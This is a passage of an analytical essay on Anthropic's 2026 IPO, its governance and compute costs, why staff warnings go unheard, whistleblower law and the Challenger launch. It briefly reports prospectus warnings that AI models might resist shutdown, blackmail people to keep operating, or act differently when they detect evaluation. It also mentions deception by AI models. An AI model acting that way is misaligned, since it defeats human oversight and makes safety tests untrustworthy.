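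The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but it could replace its four directors with people who would.

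It is unclear whether the trust would win such a fight. After reading the filing, the blogger Zvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Like OpenAI's old board, the trust also cannot make researchers stay, even if it controls Anthropic's board. No public dispute has yet tested its power. Of its four current trustees, one leads a global health charity, one leads a national security think tank, one used to run the Federal Reserve, and one teaches physics at Harvard. Zvi therefore sees the trust as a body for good governance more than for AI safety.

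The founders are much better protected against investors. Even if every public shareholder voted for faster releases, the founders could outvote them on general matters with their single F share. Unless most of the founders agree on how to use that share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. They lose this control some time after fewer than three of them remain.

The founders control the company but still have reason to care about its share price. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge reduces their personal gain from a higher price, but the causes they support would still benefit.

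Employees' wealth also depends on the share price. From the first day of trading, staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings, while most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. An employee with $5 million in shares who sold a tenth would still lose $450,000 if a delayed model cut the price by 10%. OpenAI was also preparing a share sale for its staff in June 2026, according to the Daily Tribune's *OpenAI files confidentially of IPO* (2026). Employees who can sell early have less money to lose if they object later, which matters especially at a company that has used departing employees' shares to keep them quiet.

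### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks. SpaceX had devoted 38 pages to risks in a filing of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail to keep operating, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warned that new models could arrive faster than it could evaluate and safeguard them. Models may also notice when they are being evaluated, which makes their behaviour in tests a less reliable guide to their safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

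These warnings are weak evidence of caution. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from possible shareholder accusations of hiding something, and an executive can disclose a danger without acting on it. But the warnings make it hard for Anthropic's leaders or investors to claim later that they did not know about the risks.

Securities law can also bring out information that a private company might not have disclosed. On 2 November, Anthropic said that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration in progress due to AI, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Eight days later, it told investors that it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models.

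Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The share offering did not oblige them to put profit first. Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

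Delaware law gives directors wide freedom in striking this balance. Their decision is generally lawful if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and choose something that a person of sound judgment could approve. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Directors may therefore delay a model at shareholders' expense, but the people it endangers cannot sue under this duty to force a delay.

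### Why fixed bills make delay expensive

In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. By 10 November the total had risen to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September and $451.6 billion expected before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The $451.6 billion averages about $106 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so the company has to keep growing quickly or find more money elsewhere.

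Anthropic can cancel some of these commitments. Either side can end its $34.9 billion contract with the computing provider Lambda, for example, though Anthropic said it did not intend to, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a critical column, puts the non-cancellable deals at roughly $500 billion.

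A fixed computing bill makes it more expensive for a developer to slow down, because using fewer computers no longer saves money. The bill alone should not affect the developer's choice, since it must be paid either way. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year and spends 70 on computing, which leaves 30. A delay cuts both its sales and its need for computing by a fifth. If it pays only for the computing it uses, it earns 80, spends 56 and keeps 24, so the delay costs 6. If the bill is fixed at 70, it keeps only 10, so the delay costs 20. If the delay cut both by two fifths, the developer would keep 18 if it paid only for what it used, but would lose 10 if the bill were fixed.

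Anthropic acknowledges that slower growth could strain its cash and increase the risk of default, because customers mostly pay for what they use while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Lenders and suppliers could then press for more sales even though they have no vote on safety. Some suppliers are also shareholders. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private placement, so they can profit from its growth both by selling it equipment or services and through a rise in the value of their shares.

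But a company can pause training without immediately losing customers. In the third quarter, customers wanted more computing power than Anthropic had, and it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO concerns*. If it had paused a training run then, it might have saved money by using some of the training computers to serve customers. The pause would cost it money later if rivals released better models and customers left. Fixed bills are therefore probably a stronger reason against a long pause or withdrawing a popular model than against a delay of a few weeks.

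Anthropic also had enough money to wait for a while. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it raised about $105 billion from the offering and the private placement. Together, these sums would cover the first year's commitments more than three times, but not the larger bills of later years.

Anthropic's quarterly losses are less alarming than they look. The company had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss of $23.3 billion came mainly from an accounting charge on convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. That charge grows when Anthropic becomes more valuable, so it is weak evidence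 of pressure to rush a model.

### OpenAI stays private for now

According to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026), OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026 but in September ruled out listing that year, and Altman cited AI safety. After autonomous cyberattacks and deception by AI models, the company did not consider it the "most prudent" time to list. Brockman, now its president, expects the company to be ready in 2027, according to La Región's *La creadora de ChatGPT prevé salir a Bolsa en 2027* (2026).

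Safety may not have been the only reason OpenAI postponed its listing, because its finances might have led it to do so anyway. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, some $20 billion less than planned, and its operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later reduced this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and still had trouble finding buyers, according to World Journal's *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年*, which cites the Financial Times.

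OpenAI still depends on investors while it stays private. A company that loses billions of dollars a month needs new money, and an investor who might put in a very large sum can ask for conditions that an ordinary shareholder on the Nasdaq cannot. Anthropic may now be less dependent on any single investor because it has already raised its money, although its share price still matters when it pays staff or sells more shares.

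Yet OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in the same month it was trying to raise $30 billion. This is good evidence that the need for capital does not always decide whether a model is released. It is weaker evidence that investors tolerate costly caution, because a second incident like the Hugging Face break-in could have hurt the company's value more than a delay would.

### When caution pays

Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei argues Anthropic's commercial success follows from its safety work, because businesses want models they can understand and control. This applies the "race to the top" argument to customers. Anthropic's rapid growth is consistent with it, but customers may have chosen its models because they write code well.

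Anthropic's share offering gives some indirect evidence about investors. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public benefit status could lead some of them to discount the stock. Yet Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, and they opened at $111.50. Buyers accepted little control over the company and explicit warnings about extinction. They may have valued Anthropic's caution or expected it to cost them very little.

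Research on other technology companies also suggests that investors do not always lose by giving founders control. Lichtenberg cites data on American share offerings since 1980 from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Strong companies may find it easier to demand such terms, so the figures do not show that founder control improves performance, but they do suggest that a developer can protect its leaders from shareholders and still attract investors.

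Capital can also pay for safety research. Anthropic said that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety, but its draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending. If that share stayed the same and Anthropic doubled its research budget, both its safety research and its other AI research would double. That would improve safety if the main obstacle is a fixed set of problems that more experiments could solve, but if the extra capability research creates new problems just as fast, the company would also have to raise safety's share.

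On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as necessary and not to give in to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Zvi had interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow frontier development alone, and that it expects to lose to rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. The founders have enough votes to accept lower profits for safety, but they cannot make competitors slow down.

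## Why warnings from staff go unheard

A warning from staff can change a decision only if someone raises it, the right person hears it, and that person believes it. Each step can fail for its own reasons, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a law against dismissing whistleblowers won't help someone whose manager listens to the warning but doesn't act on it.

### Concerns that nobody raises

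Organisational silence occurs when many staff withhold concerns because they think speaking up is useless or dangerous. Morrison and Milliken's *Organizational silence* (2000) treats it as a property of organisations rather than of timid individuals.

Morrison and Milliken's *Sounds of Silence* starts its explanation with managers, many of whom avoid asking for criticism because people dislike it and find it less credible and more threatening when it comes from subordinates. Some managers also assume that staff are only looking after themselves, or that disagreement is a sign of trouble. Employees notice this and talk about it with each other, but they often draw broad conclusions from too little evidence. If someone objects to a plan and later misses a promotion, colleagues may decide that the objection was the reason, whether or not it was. Meanwhile, top managers may mistake the lack of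 complaints for consensus.

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 people who worked full time in consulting, finance, advertising and other industries while studying part time for a business degree. Of these, 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought important. The most common issues were the competence of a colleague or boss (15 people) and problems with how the organisation worked (14). The table shows what they feared would happen if they spoke up. Many gave more than one reason for staying silent.

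| What people feared | Number out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Getting a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 12 |
| Damaging relationships they relied on | 11 |
| Speaking up would change nothing | 10 |
| Punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 9 |
| Harming or embarrassing somebody else | 8 |

Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. All the staff in an office can therefore know about a problem while their managers hear nothing.

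The study is small, and its volunteers knew the topic before they signed up, so the 85% is not a reliable estimate for workers in general. It also doesn't show how many concerns the same people did raise. The order of the fears is more useful, with formal punishment fourth, behind two social consequences and futility. The law can't stop colleagues from finding someone tiresome, but managers may be able to do more. NYU Stern describes later research, an experiment and two surveys, in which people who felt powerless withheld more, but this effect was much weaker if they saw their supervisor as open to suggestions.

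Frontier developers do not fit this pattern well. OpenAI staff warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in, and staff at several companies constantly discuss catastrophe among themselves. Their warnings get further than most interviewees' warnings, but until recently many of these warnings stayed inside the companies.

### Concerns shared only in private

The economist Timur Kuran studied why people hide their views from the public, and why they sometimes all stop hiding them at once. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), his paper on revolutions, uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly supporting something one privately opposes. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled the country 16 months later.

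In Kuran's model, each person weighs the rewards of taking the popular side, and the punishment it avoids, against the loss of integrity from misrepresenting their views. People ignore their own effect on the outcome because one voice among thousands hardly matters. The rewards for joining the opposition grow as more people join it, so each person has a threshold, the amount of visible opposition at which they would join too.

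Suppose ten researchers all want their company to slow down. The first two will say so publicly once one other person has, the third once two others have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Nobody speaks, although all ten agree. Then a frightening incident makes the first researcher willing to speak alone. The second follows, then the third, until all ten have spoken. But if the third had been waiting for three others instead of two, only two people would ever have spoken, and an outsider could not have told the two groups apart beforehand.

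The model therefore explains why such upheavals surprise even the people who take part in them. A rise in private discontent may change nothing visible for years. Kuran's later paper on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, *Now out of Never* (1991), argues that people who hid their opposition gave governments they despised "an aura of invincibility". The model also implies that most events that could trigger an upheaval do not. Lustick and Miodownik ran computer simulations to test Kuran's model in *When do institutions suddenly collapse?*, trying to explain how such cascades can be possible but rare.

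### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, and he still thought its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

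Coxon's posts also described something close to preference falsification. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible but "express fear privately" (Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*). His former colleagues seemed to agree. One Anthropic employee wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public," according to a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times.

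Others soon spoke up. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon the same day, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Hubinger wrote that the company was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not on course to have one, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. On Thursday two researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind publicised their concerns. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that week that AI companies needed to slow down, and on Friday Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Coxon's posts had by then received more than 150 million views, The Business Times reported. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for regulation, spoke of "a bit of a dam break" and said that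 people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist.

The order of events fits Kuran's model, in which one person acts, speaking becomes less risky, and people with slightly higher thresholds for speaking follow. Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch were all still employed when they spoke, so they had more to lose than someone who had just resigned.

But much of this opposition was already public. Many employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, as had Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman had written in 2023 that AI could do the world grievous harm. Unlike an Iranian who thought everyone else supported the Shah, a worried employee in September 2026 could see that others shared the worry. The Hugging Face break-in is also a rival explanation, since it alarmed people at several companies at the same time. Some of them might have spoken out that autumn even if Coxon had stayed.

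Staff had mostly been hiding how strongly they felt. The July statement had asked only for the option of slowing down, but in September people said that they expected to lose control, or that their employer had no plan. Kuran's model can describe this if "public opposition" means using frank language rather than supporting caution. On this reading, there was a cascade in how people talked, but it was far smaller than the shift Kuran calls a revolution. A handful of prominent people spoke frankly, and many more encouraged them in private.

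Leaders' language changed too. On the Saturday after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must improve AI more slowly, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis quickly backed his call. Executives who already held this view may have found it easier to state after their staff had done so, which makes their agreement weak evidence that they had changed their minds.

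### Contracts that buy silence

Companies can also prevent a cascade of warnings by making it expensive to be the first to speak out. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than their savings.

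Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly, refused to sign. He expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. In the example of the ten researchers, a company needs to silence only the first researcher with this kind of financial threat, not all ten.

After the report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the threat, and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

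In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. Their boldest request was that companies not retaliate against staff who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

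A reasonable objection to this last request is that an employee who decides alone what to publish may reveal trade secrets, or details that help someone misuse a model. This is the unilateralist's curse again, with the most alarmed employee deciding for everyone. The letter partly answers the objection by putting internal and official channels first and by accepting that companies may protect trade secrets, but this works only if the people who receive warnings through those channels are able and willing to act.

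### What the law now protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and turned part of the letter into law. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including a model evading its developer's control.

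Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update them monthly on the company's response to a report, and pass reports to directors at least quarterly. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

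These protections are stronger than anything the signatories had in 2024, especially because they cover some dangers that break no other law. But they would have done little for Coxon, who trained models, because they apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They also cover only reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people with suitable authority inside the company, not social media posts like his. His complaint that the whole industry was moving too fast would also be hard to present as a specific danger from one developer. California's general whistleblower law covers a wider range of staff, but only when they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law.

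European law gives more protection to people who go public. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive can protect people who go public if official channels have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger, but only if they are reporting a breach of the law. In the United States, a federal bill introduced in May 2025 proposed protecting contractors as well as employees, including when they report that a developer failed to respond to a serious danger but broke no rule.

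All these laws deal mainly with retaliation, but slightly more of the people interviewed by Milliken and colleagues worried that speaking up would be futile. SB 53's monthly updates partly address this, because a company that has to report back can't simply lose a complaint. It may still investigate and conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

### When denial spreads

Someone who has the power to act on a warning and good reason to want the truth may still explain it away. The economist Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) models how this could happen to a whole organisation at once. It starts from experiments in which people received evidence about how their intelligence ranked against others'. They adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news, and some paid to avoid learning their exact score.

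People in Bénabou's model care about what will happen to them, and they also feel dread or hope while they wait. Someone who receives bad news can accept it and change course, or suppress it and feel better for a while. The main result is that denial is contagious when other people's denial makes one's own prospects worse.

Suppose five managers run a trading strategy together. If all five continue, each gains 1 in good conditions and loses 2 in bad ones, and conditions are good 80% of the time. Each manager who continues contributes a fifth of that gain or loss and puts in effort worth 0.05. All five now see a signal that conditions are bad. Managers who accept the signal stop, and those who suppress it continue. Suppressing it leaves a manager 0.45 worse off, because continuing adds 0.4 to the manager's loss and takes 0.05 in effort. Managers also feel hope or dread about the result, which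 adds 0.3 for each unit of gain they expect and subtracts 0.3 for each unit of loss.

If the other four accept the news and stop, a manager who also stops has nothing to dread. Suppressing the signal would let the manager look forward to a gain of 1, but that hope is worth only 0.3, less than the 0.45 the manager would lose by doing so. All five therefore accept the news.

But if the other four carry on, the manager will lose 1.6 even after stopping, and the dread of knowing this lowers the manager's mood by 0.48. A manager who joins in the denial can still believe the usual odds, which give an average gain of 0.4, and the hope of that gain raises mood by 0.12. The difference in mood is 0.6, which is more than 0.45, so the manager chooses denial too. The same five people, with the same evidence, can settle into either realism or denial.

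A group can get stuck in this way, for some strength of hope and dread, when

(1 − *q*)(*H* + *L*) < (1 − *α*)*L*

where *q* is the probability of good conditions, *H* is the gain in good conditions, *L* is the loss in bad ones, and *α* is the share of the result that depends on one's own choice. The right-hand side is the damage that everyone else's denial does to each person. In the example it is 1.6, against 0.6 on the left. The condition would fail if the loss were less than a third of the gain.

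If carrying on still helps colleagues when conditions are bad, the result reverses. Colleagues' optimism then makes bad news less bad, and so easier to face. Bénabou calls this group morale, and it is useful in a sports team or in many young companies. Optimism can therefore help an organisation succeed early on, then become dangerous once the organisation takes on projects that could end in disaster.

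Denial also tends to spread from the top. Workers may lose their jobs if their boss ignores bad news, while the boss loses little if a worker is too optimistic, so workers' beliefs depend much more on the boss's than the boss's do on theirs. People who bring bad news into such an organisation are unwelcome because nearly everyone else would be miserable if they accepted it. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. He concludes that an organisation should protect dissenters before any bad news arrives, since afterwards its members may all prefer not to hear it. This is a good argument for passing laws like SB 53 early.

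### What bankers did with their own houses

The banks that packaged American mortgages into securities before 2008 are a useful test because there are two different accounts of why they ignored the danger. One is that insiders knew a crash was coming and carried on because their pay rewarded it, and the other is that they did not believe a crash was coming.

The best-known evidence for the first account is a remark by Charles Prince, then chief executive of Citigroup, to the Financial Times in July 2007: "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He plainly knew that the boom could end, but he was talking about loans for company buyouts, not mortgages, and he may not have expected it to end soon or badly. Lawsuits later uncovered emails in which bankers who helped issue mortgage securities called them garbage.

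*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined the homes that people who worked in mortgage securities bought and sold with their own money. The study took names from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006 and traced their homes through public records. Most were vice presidents or managing directors who traded or issued mortgage securities. The study compared them with stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and lawyers who did not specialise in property, with about 400 people in each group. The analysts were a useful comparison because they worked for similar firms and probably also received large bonuses in those years.

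Someone who foresaw the housing crash had a strong reason to act. House prices in twenty large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. In Los Angeles they fell by more than 40%, so a second home bought there for $1 million at the peak would have lost over $400,000 in value by the end of 2011. A manager who foresaw the crash could have sold before the fall, or at least avoided buying more property between 2004 and 2006.

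On average the managers did neither, and instead increased their exposure to housing during the boom, particularly by buying second homes and moving to more expensive houses. Their homes performed significantly worse as investments than those of either comparison group. Managers did especially badly if they worked on the selling side of the business, or at firms whose share prices did poorly in the crisis. In a preliminary version of the study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) found that property lawyers, who knew the housing market but did not work in securitisation, also did better with their own homes than the managers.

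This is strong evidence against the idea that most of these managers knew what was coming, but it does not show that they were in denial. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that even someone who weighed all the evidence rationally might have missed the bubble, and that the managers could have protected themselves in ways that don't appear in property records, such as betting against housing shares. An average can also hide a few people who saw the danger, and theirs are the warnings that matter here.

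Other evidence makes it less likely that honest ignorance is the full explanation. Bénabou cites research showing that banks' analysts understood fairly well how mortgage securities would perform if house prices fell, but gave that scenario a very low probability, even after prices had started to fall across the country. The banks also kept many of these securities and lost heavily on them. At Bear Stearns, which collapsed in 2008, employees held 30% of the shares until the last day. The banks had analysed the danger, but people with a great deal to lose judged it too unlikely to act on.

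Frontier AI has most of the features that Bénabou thinks encourage denial. It is a new and complex technology that is usually profitable but could cause a disaster, and many of its developers have much of their wealth in their employer's shares. They can't escape the worst outcome by changing jobs. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon says that many people at OpenAI have not deeply absorbed the risks, which is what Bénabou's model would lead one to expect.

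Anthropic is harder to explain this way. Coxon says that people there understand the danger well and race anyway because they believe nobody else will act responsibly, whereas in Bénabou's model, people who face the facts stop. If there is denial at Anthropic, it probably concerns the belief that the race cannot be stopped and that Anthropic makes it safer by taking part. That belief is comforting for people who work there, but it may also be true.

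Researchers could not easily repeat the housing study for AI. Bankers who expected a crash could sell their homes, but AI researchers who expect a catastrophe have no comparable asset to sell. The nearest equivalent is probably giving up a well-paid job.

### Leaving or staying

Several people have chosen to leave. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged others to leave in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

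People who leave can speak more freely, and they stop lending their reputation for care to a company they think is careless. If enough of them go, the company may also find it harder to recruit. The usual objection is that departures remove cautious people from the company's decisions. Suppose ten people advise on a release, and the company will wait if their average estimate of the chance of disaster is above 5%. Three put the chance at 20% and seven at 1%, so the average is 6.7% and the company waits. If one of the worried advisers resigns, the average falls to 5.2% and the company still waits. If a second resigns, it falls to 3.4% and the company goes ahead, even though no adviser has changed their estimate.

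The argument that worried advisers should stay to keep their influence assumes that the company gives weight to their views. If it hears them out and releases the model anyway, they lose no influence by leaving, and their presence may even reassure outsiders that somebody careful is in charge. They are also badly placed to judge whether their views count, because anyone who wants to keep a good job has a reason to overestimate their own influence.

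Whether someone should leave also depends on their job. Coxon's work at Anthropic made its models more capable, so by his own argument his departure was no loss to safety. Robinson, before leaving OpenAI, was in charge of telling the public how safe its models were, and a successor might be less frank. The case for leaving is therefore weaker for someone in a job like Robinson's, unless the company is already preventing them from doing it honestly.

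Staff can act together instead of resigning alone or staying and keeping quiet. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. According to The Irish Times, it aims to help workers collectively hold companies to their safety commitments, and Mishkin asked those who remain to think about "how to use your leverage in staying". Coxon similarly urged researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions.

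In 2023, OpenAI's employees showed how much leverage they have when their threat to leave brought Altman back. A joint threat to stop work on a model unless it passes an agreed test could be just as powerful. It would be harder to organise, because staff would be risking the value of their shares, whereas bringing Altman back helped to protect a planned share sale.

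## How safety commitments weaken, and when they hold

Staff can hold a company to its safety commitments only if those commitments are still in place when they are needed, and many are not. A company may drop a promise because keeping it has become expensive, because years without an accident have made the danger seem ordinary, or because it has learned that the promise was a mistake. Outsiders often cannot tell which reason applies.

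### Promises that are cheap to make

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why a sensible promise can be hard to keep. Suppose a government wants to stop people building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. If people build anyway, the government's best choice is to protect them. Builders can predict this, so they ignore the announcement. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is the best plan to announce but not the best one to carry out later, even though the government's goals and information have not changed.

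An AI developer that promises to pause if a model proves too dangerous can face the same problem. Suppose the promise brings it recruits and goodwill worth 3. Pausing would mean a loss of 10 as rivals gained ground, but the developer sees only a 20% chance of having to pause, so the expected loss is 2 and the promise is worth making. By the time the dangerous model arrives, the developer has already had the benefit of the goodwill. It would now lose 10 by keeping the promise and, say, 4 in damaged reputation by breaking it, so it breaks it. Anyone who knew these numbers at the start would have given it no goodwill. For the promise to be believed, the developer needs to face a penalty of more than 10 for breaking it.

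A developer that weakens a safety commitment is honestly correcting a mistake if it would have written a different promise had it known at the start how things would turn out. If it would still have wanted to bind itself to the original one, it has given in to temptation.

### The night before Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch, and in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she describes what she calls the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept warning signs as normal because earlier ones weren't followed by disaster.

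The design did not allow for any damage to the rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded one of them. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, studied the problem. Tests indicated that a ring would still seal with nearly twice as much erosion, and there was a second ring behind it. The engineers and NASA's managers therefore classed the erosion as an acceptable risk. When worse damage appeared in 1984 and 1985, they analysed it again and expanded their definition of acceptable risk to include it.

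The evening before the launch, when unusual cold was forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA in a conference call not to launch below 53°F (12°C). The coldest launch so far had been at that temperature, and gas had leaked badly past the first ring. NASA's managers challenged the evidence, and one said he was appalled by the recommendation. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, in which one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation without the engineers' agreement.

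The engineers had argued their case poorly. They cited leaks on one cold flight and on another at 75°F, which made temperature look unimportant, and they left out the flights with no damage. Of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters could be examined, seven had damaged rings in these joints. Those seven included all four launches below 65°F but only three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven would be about 1 in 250. Analysts chose the 65°F cutoff after the accident, which makes the odds look more extreme than they should, but the pattern was already in the data before the launch.

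Vaughan argues that the pressure to launch Challenger worked mainly by shaping what people regarded as normal. She rejects the popular account, in which managers knew the danger and gambled to keep to the schedule. The managers followed NASA's rules, which demanded numerical evidence, and the engineers who objected the night before the launch had themselves accepted erosion in the joint for years. A disaster would also have hurt the shuttle programme far more than another delay. However, the engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned Thiokol's management six months earlier that the joint could cost lives, which counts against Vaughan's account because it shows that the danger had not become normal to everyone.

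The record of safe flights had also reassured people more than it should have. Even if every launch had carried a 4% chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still have happened about 38% of the time. A larger penalty for breaking the rules would not have helped much, because the people involved thought they were following them. A rule that doubt counts against launching might have helped, because that night the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe rather than, as usual, that it was safe.

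### What OpenAI promised

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI made this unusually bold promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for precautions.

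OpenAI has never announced that a rival met this condition. It judges for itself whether a rival is close enough, is careful enough and has the right values, so nobody outside can show that it has broken the promise. Sceptics can cite its years of competition with Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, as a sign that the clause has little effect in practice.

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI now argues that competition gives users more choice and limits the concentration of power, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This argument conflicts with the 2018 clause, which would have increased concentration by putting two leading projects behind a single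 effort. OpenAI may have honestly changed its mind, since a single dominant developer would be hard for anyone to check, but the argument also suits a company that has investors to repay.

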